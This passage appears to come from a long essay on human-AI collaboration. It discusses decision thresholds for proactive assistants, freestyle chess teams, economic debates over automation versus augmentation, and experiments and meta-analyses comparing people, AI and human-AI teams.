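With these values, the system should wait when *p* is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75. At each threshold, two options have equal expected utility. For example, waiting is worth 1 − 0.8*p* and asking is worth 0.8, so they are equal at *p* = 0.25.

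The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted appointment window does more harm, so the system should be more certain before it acts. Questions can also become too annoying to be worth asking. In the example, if a question were worth less than 0.6, the system should never ask one and should switch from waiting to acting at *p* = 0.5.

Horvitz added other ways to limit the damage from a bad guess. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. It also waited before offering help, because users wanted more time with longer messages before accepting it.

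The rule is still used as a teaching model. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, calls Horvitz's paper "the foundational framework for proactive intelligent systems". But as a system gets better at predicting what its user wants, *p* will more often be close to 0 or 1 and the system will have less reason to ask, so the rule doesn't favour partnership for its own sake. LookOut's rule covered uncertainty about the user's goals, but a person may have other things to contribute. The agent that reviewed the bakery's contract had its user's goal right and was wrong about the cargo. An agent that is confident of a false assumption won't ask about it, so the rule depends on how well the system estimates its own uncertainty.

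### Teams in chess

Chess has the best-known record of what happens to a partnership as the machine improves. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The following year, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both used computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. He concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match suggests that a computer can narrow the gap between two players, but it can't show whether a human with a computer was better than a computer alone, because no computer played alone.

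A "freestyle" chess tournament in 2005 did test this, by letting people and computers enter in any combination. The chess supercomputer Hydra entered on two machines, and neither reached the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). With four players left, ChessBase tentatively concluded in *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) that the strongest player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. Four days later, ChessBase reported in *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) that two American amateurs with three computers had beaten the grandmasters' teams. The amateurs were rated 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters are typically rated about 2500 or more.

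Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. He concluded that weak players with a machine and a better process could beat both a strong computer and strong players with a machine and a worse process. This is encouraging for designers of collaborative agents because the people in these teams were adding something to machines that could already beat them. Kasparov thought computers had become too strong for contests against people after 2004. But this was one tournament, the teams chose their own members and equipment, and nobody varied the process while holding the rest constant.

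The advantage soon looked less secure. In April 2006, a team "driven by the program Hydra" won the second event (ChessBase, *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*, 2006). Two Czech players working with computers won the fourth that October (Nickel, *Xakru is the new Freestyle Champion*). In June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first in the qualifying stage of the sixth event, which had 112 participants (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It then finished sixth in the final. The programmer and chess master Vasik Rajlich won the final with his wife, Iweta, also a chess master (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

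Teams therefore still had an edge in the summer of 2007, though in two years machines playing alone had gone from being eliminated early to topping a qualifier. These results don't show when the edge disappeared. Kasparov wrote in a later book, which Collins quotes in *Garry Kasparov’s Deep Thinking*, that machines would be better than humans at chess for the rest of history, but this claim is about people playing alone. The belief that a person now adds nothing to the best programs rests mostly on how much stronger the programs have become, and is less well documented than the teams' early success.

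Even so, chess is a warning for the agenda, because what people add to one generation of machines may no longer help a few versions later. Part of what the amateurs contributed in 2005 was choosing which positions their computers should examine, which better software can do for itself. Researchers could also easily miss the point when people stop contributing. A weak player with a chess program will always beat the same player without one, so researchers who compared only those two would keep seeing success long after the person had become useless. They also need to compare the team with the machine alone, as do researchers running modern team experiments.

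The analogy has limits. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. Kasparov also points out that both players can see all the information. At work, people often have information that the machine lacks, as the bakery's dispatch manager did, and they may disagree about what counts as a good result. Licklider gave people the job of setting goals and criteria, which in chess are already set by the rules. But hidden information alone may not give people an advantage for long. Kasparov contrasted chess with poker, where players conceal their cards, and noted that computers were already improving at poker too.

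Computers did help young chess players learn faster, by giving them a strong opponent at home and a database of millions of games. Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster stood until 1991, and by 2010 others had broken it twenty times. But these players used their improved skill in tournaments that ban computer help, while employers have no such rule and can buy a program instead of hiring someone with the skill.

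### What became ordinary

Many of the tools that Licklider and Engelbart described are now ordinary products. People sit at their own screens, rearrange text, search the literature and plot a graph in seconds. Licklider later founded a research office at the US defence research agency that funded Engelbart's laboratory. Stefik cites two historians who credit the vision of Licklider and his colleague Robert Taylor with starting the development of personal computing, graphical interfaces and the internet, but acknowledges that other histories give more credit to cheap and powerful chips.

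Engelbart's larger plan for new working methods and training fared worse. He is famous for the computer mouse, although the Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Vision for Humanity* says technology was never his main focus. His keyset, a small one-handed keyboard that took practice to learn, never became as popular as the mouse. The institute, which promotes his ideas, says in *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* that research and markets fell "way short" of his framework. The ideas that sold best were those that people could adopt without much training or a reorganised workplace. White-box agents may face the same difficulty, since they require more from their users than black-box agents do.

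The computer partner also remained largely a research idea. Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, lists nine names researchers have given to versions of it, from "man-machine symbiosis" to "human-AI teaming", and finds that human-computer interaction still lacks clear patterns for designing how an agent should behave in a collaboration. This supports Unger and Narayanan's complaint that computer science has no systematic account of collaborative AI, even in human-computer interaction, where they find its roots. Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, ask where the field has been while AI patents focused on replacing tasks, an emphasis they attribute to rewards for cutting costs.

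Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle to symbiosis. He observed that people give each other goals but had to give computers every step. Language models have largely removed this obstacle, and a user can now discuss a half-formed problem with a computer much as Licklider hoped. They have also made it easier to skip the discussion, because a user can state a goal and leave the rest to the computer.

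## Economic theory on whether AI's direction can be chosen

When someone gives a computer a goal and leaves the rest to it, the computer takes over tasks from a person. Economists have a standard method for working out how this affects jobs and pay. They disagree about whether anyone can design AI to leave workers better off, and some of the people building AI think nobody can choose its direction.

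### The task model

In the task model, production is a set of tasks, and either workers or machines do each one. Wiring an office, for example, involves planning the routes, laying the cable, stripping it and testing the result.

Automation takes some tasks away from workers but can increase demand for the tasks they still do. A robot that lays cable takes that work away from electricians. It also makes wiring cheaper, so customers may order more of it, and electricians still have to plan and test it. Electricians have more work overall only if the extra orders more than make up for the lost task.

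Augmentation also has an uncertain effect on demand for workers. An electrician who swaps a hand wire stripper for an electric one finishes sooner, so the same orders require fewer electricians. New tasks raise demand more reliably. Ethernet and fibre-optic cabling, for example, created work that required skills electricians hadn't needed before.

Acemoglu and colleagues, who use most of these examples, sort technologies into five kinds:

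| Kind of technology | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Hardly changes |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric stripper | Could rise or fall | Hardly changes |
| Automating | Cable-laying robot | Falls | Falls |
| Task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics | Rises | Rises |
| Expertise-levelling | Blood oximeter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | Could rise or fall |

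Labour's share is the part of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of machines and other capital. The oximeter is "expertise-levelling" because it lets a medical technician read a patient's blood oxygen in seconds. Without it, one person had to draw blood, another to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result.

Acemoglu and colleagues call only the task-creating kind "unambiguously pro-worker". By their standard, the augmentation that Unger and Narayanan want more of may or may not help workers. An agent that doubled a lawyer's speed would belong in the same row as the cable stripper, unless it also let lawyers do valuable work that nobody had done before, which would put it in the task-creating row.

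New tasks also explain why two centuries of automation haven't driven labour's share toward zero. The share rose in the United States between 1900 and 1980, and it is higher in rich, heavily automated countries than in poor ones. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 60% of American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But labour's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016. Much of the new work after 1980 was professional, technical or managerial, which put it out of reach for many of the factory and office workers who had lost their jobs to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) warned that AI seemed likely to make this pattern worse, but argued that nothing about the technology made this inevitable.

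### Why markets might automate too much

Anyone arguing for steering AI has to explain why firms would choose badly if left alone. Erik Brynjolfsson gives one explanation in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He directs the Stanford lab where Unger works, and Unger and Narayanan link to the essay when they call some attempts at total automation deeply unpromising. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

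Brynjolfsson's main concern is power. When a firm can't do without its workers, they can insist on a share of what they help create, and they also gain a voice in politics. If machines could do all their work, they would depend on whoever controlled the machines. A fully automated economy could still share its wealth widely, but the people receiving it could do little if the owners later decided to keep it. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap, in which people without power have no way to improve their position.

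This argument also explains why the trade in process traces matters economically. While knowledge is only in a worker's head, nobody can buy it outright, so the worker keeps the bargaining power that comes with it. Once a company has turned that knowledge into data, it can own it and gather it in one place.

Brynjolfsson also thinks automation creates less value than augmenting people's abilities. He imagines an inventor 3,500 years ago who built machines that did all the work of ancient Greece, from herding sheep to making pots. The Greeks would have had unlimited leisure and clay pots, but their health and living standards would have been far below ours, because most of the value created since then lies in new goods and services. This argument applies only to machines that copy existing work, whereas advocates of full automation expect machines that can also invent.

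Brynjolfsson also uses "augmentation" more broadly than Acemoglu and colleagues. He means technology that lets people do things they never could before, which is closer to their category of task-creating technology. His claims about the value of augmentation therefore don't automatically apply to a tool that helps people do the same work faster.

Brynjolfsson gives several reasons why the market favours automation. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the goal is achievable. Managers find it easier to replace one worker's task with a machine than to redesign a business, and labour is usually their largest cost. Governments tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021, the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Finally, a firm that lays people off doesn't pay for the harm to their families and towns.

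Acemoglu and colleagues add that automation can be profitable even when it makes the economy less productive, if workers earn "rents", meaning pay above what they could get elsewhere. In a hypothetical example, a worker earns $30 an hour but could earn only $20 in another job, and a machine can do the same work for $25. Automating saves the firm $5 an hour but costs the worker $10, so together they are $5 worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms target automation at tasks with high rents. Managers in conflict with a union have another reason to automate, because it makes them less dependent on the union's members.

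AI developers then build what these customers want. Leading AI firms already know how to make and sell automation software, and start-ups tend to build products that the large firms will buy. Firms that expect AGI within a few years also see little point in investing in tools for workers.

These mechanisms are plausible, but Acemoglu and colleagues have little evidence of how much they tilt AI investment. They acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist and call their own assessment informal. They also consider that tools for workers may simply be less profitable, though they doubt that this is the whole explanation. According to the abstract of their National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 34854, the version that Unger and Narayanan cite, market failures "may lead to underinvestment" in pro-worker AI. The evidence supports this wording over the stronger one in the version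 that the Brookings Institution published, where the failures "lead to systematic underinvestment".

### Which tasks the machine takes

Autor and Thompson's essay *Beyond Job Displacement*, in the same volume of the *Digitalist Papers* as Unger's, is about which of a job's tasks a machine takes over. It doesn't argue that markets automate too much.

They compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two occupations that seemed equally likely to disappear when computers arrived in offices 40 years ago. Accounting software took over the clerks' filing and simple arithmetic and left them with the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so employment fell by 32% while wages rose by 39%. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the harder tasks, tracking and pricing, and left them to count and stock. More people could do this work, so employment rose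 by 175% while wages fell by 13%.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise a task requires by how specialised the vocabulary in its description was. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18% and employment tended to fall. This pattern is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the measure is indirect and much else changed in these occupations over the period.

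Neither group of clerks clearly did better. If the wage figures are averages, the total pay of accounting clerks fell by about 5%, while that of inventory clerks more than doubled. Accounting clerks who kept their jobs gained, as did people who became inventory clerks because they had no better option, but experienced inventory clerks lost.

A single tool can also affect workers in the same occupation differently. Autor and Thompson expect AI coding tools to relieve senior engineers of routine work and raise their pay. Writing working code is the expert part of a junior engineer's job, so the same tools may lower junior engineers' pay while letting more people into the job. A developer who wanted to build a pro-worker coding tool would have to decide which workers to help.

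### Tadepalli's objection

In the blog post *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, published on 23 November, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) goes further and denies that a technology can be pro-worker in itself. He is arguing against Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, who define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Tadepalli accepts that expanding workers' abilities is a feature of a tool, but argues that the value of those abilities depends on how much customers want the product, which the tool's designer doesn't control.

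Fertiliser is the clearest example. It makes each farm worker more productive without doing any of their tasks. But people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms can meet demand with fewer workers.

Tadepalli's second example comes from the essayist David Oks. Cash machines automated part of a bank teller's job, but banks then opened more branches, which helped teller employment. The iPhone, which wasn't designed to imitate tellers, made mobile banking possible. Customers then stopped needing branches, and teller jobs disappeared. This example is weaker than the fertiliser one because a banking app takes over transactions that tellers once handled, so the app counts as automation even if the phone doesn't.

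The economists he criticises concede much of this. Acemoglu and colleagues discuss "More Like This", a search tool for US patent examiners, and call it pro-worker only tentatively. Examiners might use the time it saves to compare inventions more deeply, or they might just do the same work faster. Acemoglu and colleagues also compare an AI assistant that guides cleaners with the app that Amazon uses to direct and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two differ little as technology and that the real difference is the employer's intent. Brynjolfsson, too, doubts that any official could define in advance which innovations augment people.

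Tadepalli gives no figures, but an invented example shows how the objection works. A product takes ten hours of labour at a fixed wage of $10 an hour and has no other costs. Its price always equals its cost, so it sells for $100. The elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly customers respond to the price. If the price falls from $100 to *p*, sales grow by a factor of (100/*p*)^ε. At an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles sales.

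Suppose AI takes over five of the ten hours and costs $10 per product. The five remaining hours cost $50, so the price falls to $60. Each product needs half as much labour as before, and total hours change by a factor of

½ × (100/60)^ε.

This is greater than 1 only if ε is greater than ln 2 / ln(100/60), or about 1.36.

Now suppose that AI doubles the workers' speed instead and costs nothing. The product again takes five hours, but the price falls to $50. Total hours change by a factor of ½ × 2^ε, so they fall whenever the elasticity is below 1. If workers put in 1,000 hours before AI arrived, the totals afterwards are:

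| Elasticity of demand | Hours after automation | Hours after augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 645 | 707 |
| 1.0 | 833 | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 923 | 1,149 |
| 1.5 | 1,076 | 1,414 |
| 2.0 | 1,389 | 2,000 |

Augmentation cuts work hours by almost 30% when customers respond weakly to price, as with food, while automation raises them by nearly 40% when customers respond strongly. Knowing only whether AI automates or augments work is therefore not enough to predict whether workers will gain or lose hours.

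Augmentation does better in every row only because it was free. If the tool that doubles workers' speed also cost $10 per product, the price would be $60 and the two columns would be identical, because workers would spend five hours on each product and customers would pay the same price either way. In this example, the difference between automation and augmentation has no effect of its own on total hours.

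### What the objection leaves out

The example assumes a fixed wage, but wages depend on the kind of technology. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an AI tool that makes aircraft maintenance so simple that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it. Even if airlines then hired more mechanics, pay would fall because the job would no longer require a scarce skill. A second imaginary tool advises trained mechanics on difficult repairs that still require their training. Both tools could lead to the same total hours of work, but mechanics would have good reason to prefer the second.

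App-based taxi services show that this can happen. Between 2000 and 2018, employment of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew substantially, while their average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the economy-wide average. Acemoglu and colleagues think the apps probably explain both changes, because drivers no longer had to know the streets. Counting hours alone would make this look like a success for workers.

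New tasks also change the calculation. Suppose AI takes over five hours of work for $10, as before, but workers spend three hours on a new service, fitting each product to its buyer. The product now takes eight hours of labour and costs $90. If the improvement leads customers to buy 20% more at any given price, total hours rise whenever the elasticity is above about 0.39, compared with 1.36 for automation alone. But the 20% depends on customers, so Tadepalli's point applies to new tasks as well. New tasks can also be poorly paid. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, and the work paid little because almost anyone could learn it.

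The objection is weakest when automation is nearly complete. If AI took over nine of the ten hours at the same rate of $2 an hour, the price would fall to $28, and the elasticity would have to exceed about 1.81 for people's total hours to rise. If AI took over all ten, no elasticity would be high enough, because extra sales would create no extra work for people. Total automation is the main target of Unger and Narayanan's essay, and in that case the direction of the technology matters however much demand responds to lower prices.

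Tadepalli concludes that economic policy should concentrate on sharing the gains. Brynjolfsson's trap is a reply to this, because people who have lost their bargaining power may be unable to make anyone share. He compares AI to free trade. Economists recommended that countries open their markets and compensate those who lost out, but the winners gained power and reneged on the compensation. The theoretical paper *Steering Technological Progress* finds that steering is more worthwhile where social safety nets are less efficient. Steering also becomes more worthwhile at first as technology makes labour less valuable, but beyond a critical point it becomes less effective, and the paper concludes that governments should then redistribute more. If Brynjolfsson is right, workers would by then have the least power to demand redistribution.

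Tadepalli is therefore right that nobody can certify a tool as good for workers by inspecting it. A designer can know, for example, whether the tool still requires a scarce skill and whether it leaves any of the work to people. These features affect pay and power, but they don't determine what happens to employment.

The objection weakens Unger and Narayanan's economic hopes more than their technical proposals. Whether an agent lets a lawyer see and correct its assumptions does not depend on the demand for contracts. But such white-box agents could make lawyers so productive that firms need fewer of them.

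### The determinist case

Tadepalli thinks the design of AI matters less than the economy around it. Determinists think people can't choose the design in the long run. The fullest recent statement of this view is *The future of AI is already written* by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI. Mechanize's founding announcement, quoted in Zvi's *You Better Mechanize*, gives its goal as "the full automation of the economy". The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, so the founders have a commercial interest in its conclusion, though the argument may still be sound.

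They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people build. They argue that each invention depends on earlier ones, and that once those exist, someone will soon make it. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Whole societies converge too. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies.

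Barnett and colleagues then argue that societies can't refuse a technology that brings a large and rapid advantage. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. They think the near halt to nuclear power in the United States isn't a counterexample, because coal, oil and gas could do the same job for about the same price.

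They say AI that replaces people would bring this kind of advantage. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They think the same reasoning applies to nearly every job. They concede that AI will augment people in the short run, and that regulation or delay may be possible.

Their historical evidence supports a narrower claim than the one they make. Simultaneous discoveries suggest that inventions appear when the conditions are right, so someone will probably build highly autonomous agents. Unger and Narayanan can accept this, because they want a larger share of research to go to collaboration, and a world with autonomous agents could still have good collaborative ones. The comparison between civilisations also depends on which similarities one lists. The Inca, for example, ran a large empire with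 records on knotted cords and no conventional written script.

The argument also relies on "unavoidable economic incentives", but people create some of them. Governments chose to tax wages more heavily than capital gains, and they could change that. If Acemoglu and colleagues are right about rents, some firms automate even when it makes production less efficient. Barnett and colleagues also warn that a nation that doesn't adopt AI will fall behind. That may well be true, but a nation could adopt AI widely and still use much of it to augment its workers.

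The robot cleaners example shows why automation is attractive to a firm, which can expand without finding more people. The case for automation is most convincing for work that someone can describe completely in advance. A clean room is easy to specify, but the bakery's contract depended on a fact that only the dispatch manager knew. Automating tasks also doesn't always eliminate the job. Mechanize itself points out in *How to fully automate software engineering* that compilers generate nearly all machine code but came nowhere near eliminating software jobs.

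Barnett and colleagues set no date for the long run, which makes their claim hard to refute. They dismiss the worldwide halt to human cloning because it has lasted only about a generation, and they could dismiss any other successful restraint as a delay. But a delay of a generation covers most of a working life. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, and Autor and Thompson write that working-class living standards took five decades to start rising. Even if people can't change where a technology ends up, they can change what happens on the way. *Human agency at stake*, a LessWrong essay, accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that this inevitability isn't what curtails human agency.

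Chess supports the determinists better than aluminium does, because human-computer teams had an advantage there only briefly. Autor and Thompson think the same may be happening in customer service. If it happens in many occupations, collaborative agents will be a temporary stage before automation, much as Licklider expected.

Barnett and colleagues argue, in discussing nuclear power, that a society can restrain a technology when a substitute works about as well and costs nearly as little. Applying this rule to AI gives a way to test their prediction, because a person working with a collaborative agent is a substitute for an autonomous agent. Their reasoning implies that people can choose between the two when the team does about as well at a similar cost. If the autonomous agent is much better or cheaper, keeping a person in the work will mean accepting worse results or higher costs.

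## Experiments on people working with AI

Many experiments have tested whether a person with AI does as well as the AI alone, usually by giving people an AI system's advice and scoring their answers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Few experiments tested anything like a white-box agent, so the results apply more directly to AI advice than to the agents Unger and Narayanan want researchers to build.

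### Two standards for a team

Experimenters can judge a human-AI team by two standards. Augmentation means the team does better than the person alone. Complementarity, which many researchers call synergy, means the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is the natural measure where law or safety requires a person to decide, while complementarity matters to an employer who is free to use the AI by itself.

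A team can easily meet one standard and miss the other. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the main example is an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In two of them, people had to spot fake hotel reviews or classify pictures of birds:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
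| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With hotel reviews, the AI improved people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. With birds, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone.

Two kinds of mistake hold teams back. Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, and the person always chose one of their two answers, then out of 1,000 hotel reviews both would be right about 400 times and both wrong about 120 times. In the other 480 or so, exactly one would be right, and 69% of the time it would be the AI. To beat the AI, people would have to pick the right answer in more than 69% of these cases. The team's actual score implies that they managed about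 60%.

The same calculation for the bird pictures gives a success rate of about 86%, compared with what would be 61% for people who always trusted themselves. These figures are only rough, because some cases are hard for everyone and so real mistakes aren't independent. But they explain why a team can fail even when each member knows things the other doesn't, since someone still has to recognise which of them is right.

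### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone collected 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, teams did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

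The average combines opposite results. Teams outperformed both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where it was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer, which fits the results for the bird and hotel review tasks.

Teams did worse than their better member by 0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing a text. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, although the gain in creation tasks was based on only 34 results and could have been due to chance.

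In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving some subtasks to people and others to the AI. Their average gain was 0.22, but they produced only four results, so the true gain could easily be zero. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence that people advised by a good AI often do worse than the AI would alone, but it provides little evidence about teams that divide the work, like Narayanan's crane operator and crane.

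If the pattern holds over time, it is also discouraging for collaboration. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, those tasks will move from the group where teams gained to the group where they lost. This is roughly what happened to chess teams. But the 2024 comparison is between different experiments, and nobody followed one task through several generations of AI.

### What newer experiments add

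The 2024 meta-analysis covered mostly non-generative AI, so it left open whether people would make better teams with systems they could talk to. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, had AI agents search for experiments with generative AI, read the papers and extract the numbers. The agents repeat the process as new papers appear. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers.

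The findings hardly changed. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. When the researchers removed experiments with unusual results, the shortfall shrank to 0.20. Teams that divided the labour did better on both comparisons, though this is only a correlation, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone. The rest cannot show whether people working with AI did better than the AI would have done by itself, a comparison that chess showed to be necessary. The 54 may also be unrepresentative, because researchers are more likely to test an AI alone on tasks it can finish alone. The shortfall of 0.35 may therefore not apply to work that neither a person nor an AI could do alone.

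One large experiment came closer to real professional work. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and asked them to reproduce the results of published social science articles. Some teams worked without AI, some had AI assistance, and some only guided an AI that did the checking. According to the working-paper version, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, teams without AI succeeded about as often as AI-assisted teams and 57 percentage points more often than AI-led teams. They also found more of the serious errors in the articles, 0.7 more per team than the AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than the AI-led teams.

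This result doesn't fit the 2024 meta-analysis, in which people who were better than the AI gained from working with it. The people here were far better than the AI but gained nothing measurable. The AI may have distracted them from the articles, but the comparison of teams can't show whether it did. The AI-led result is the most likely to be out of date, because it depends on what general-purpose language models could do when the teams used them.

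Other experiments show how overreliance happens. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to the AI almost never declined. They answered correctly about a third as often as participants without access, and were nearly twice as confident. It made no difference whether they asked for the advice or the software displayed it unprompted.

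Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones led participants to follow the AI less and decline more often, though still far less often than people without AI. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments measure how much damage bad advice does, but not whether people rely on AI too much overall. Following equally confident advice from an AI that was right 90% of the time might be sensible.

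Expertise offers some protection against AI errors. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026), an MIT News article, describes research on diagnosing skin cancer in which non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. A white-box agent may therefore be safer for lawyers to use than for people who can't afford a lawyer.

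People can also contribute without making the final choice. *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, from the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, summarises a study by Felipe Yáñez and colleagues. The study used a formula to combine people's judgements with a machine's, taking into account how confident each was. The combination could beat both, even at tasks where the AI was already better than people. So people have something to add to a stronger AI, but much of it gets lost when they decide for themselves whether to follow its advice. The more accurate arrangement lets the formula make the final choice, which is awkward for anyone who values collaboration as a way to keep people in control.

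### A model of when advice helps

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why some experiments find gains and others find losses. Its model, which MIT publicised on 30 November, covers a yes-or-no decision by someone who has their own evidence and then receives an AI's recommendation.

The model depends on how much of the AI's evidence the person already has, which Kong and colleagues call the overlap, and on how the person combines that evidence with their own. Someone unaware of the overlap counts the shared evidence twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. The person may also trust the AI too much or too little, and so give its evidence the wrong weight.

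An invented example shows how double counting can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A doctor scores evidence for a disease with positive numbers and evidence against it with negative ones. A blood test scores +2 and a physical examination −3, for a total of −1, so the doctor correctly rules the disease out. An AI that has seen only the blood test then reports +2. If the doctor treats this as new evidence, the total becomes +1 and the diagnosis is wrong. A doctor who distrusted the AI a little too much, and gave its report only a quarter of the weight, would reach −0.5 and still be right despite counting the blood test twice.

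Kong and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let *h* and *a* measure how informative the person's and the AI's evidence is, and let λ be the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. For someone who ignores the overlap and trusts the AI fully, the team's accuracy is

Φ( (*h* + *a*) / √(2(*h* + *a* + 2λ*a*)) ),

where Φ is the function that gives the area under a normal bell curve. The person alone has an accuracy of Φ(√(*h*/2)), and the AI alone has Φ(√(*a*/2)). The term 2λ*a* is the penalty for double counting. Setting *h* to 1 makes the person right 76.0% of the time, and the formula then gives these results:

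| Overlap | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76.0% | 67.3% | 78.0% | Team |
| 30% | 76.0% | 89.0% | 88.0% | AI |
| 90% | 76.0% | 67.3% | 75.2% | Person |
| 90% | 76.0% | 74.9% | 76.3% | Team |
| 90% | 76.0% | 77.1% | 76.9% | AI |

A weak AI that is right 67.3% of the time helps when most of its evidence is new to the person, but hurts when it mostly repeats what the person already knows. When the AI and the person share most of their evidence, the team is the best choice only if the AI's accuracy is close to the person's.

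Improving the AI can make the team less accurate at first. With 90% overlap, improving a useless AI until it is right 65% of the time lowers the team's accuracy from 76.0% to 75.1%. Further improvement then raises it. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a copy of MIT's news story, says the team in such cases does worse than either the person or the AI would alone. In the model, the team does worse than the person but still better than the AI.

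Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap and trusted the AI to the right degree would never do worse with the AI than the person or the AI would alone. In the model, teams fail only because of how the person combines the evidence, so better design or training could in principle prevent every failure.

Kong and colleagues suggest several ways to intervene. An organisation can withhold a weak AI that mostly repeats what its staff know, offer a moderately good one as an assistant, and let a strong one decide alone. Developers can train the AI on cases that people tend to get wrong, which reduces the overlap and can improve the team's performance even if the AI gets no more accurate. Designers can also warn users who are likely to double-count and encourage those who ignore good advice to trust the AI more. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) gives the example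 of a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. The software could show how uncertain the AI is and prompt the radiologist to look for other information.

White-box agents might also help with overlap. A doctor who saw that the AI's opinion came from the same blood test would have less reason to count it again. Kong and colleagues didn't test this prediction, which comes from the model.

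Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, an existing experiment in which crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered alone, then saw a response from one of two language models and answered again. Across the 2,199 pairs of answers analysed, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Teams using the stronger language model, GPT-4o, scored 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. Teams using the weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.5%, and Llama alone scored 78.7%, a difference too small to show which did better. Both language models date from 2024, and current ones would probably outperform crowdworkers by a wider margin.

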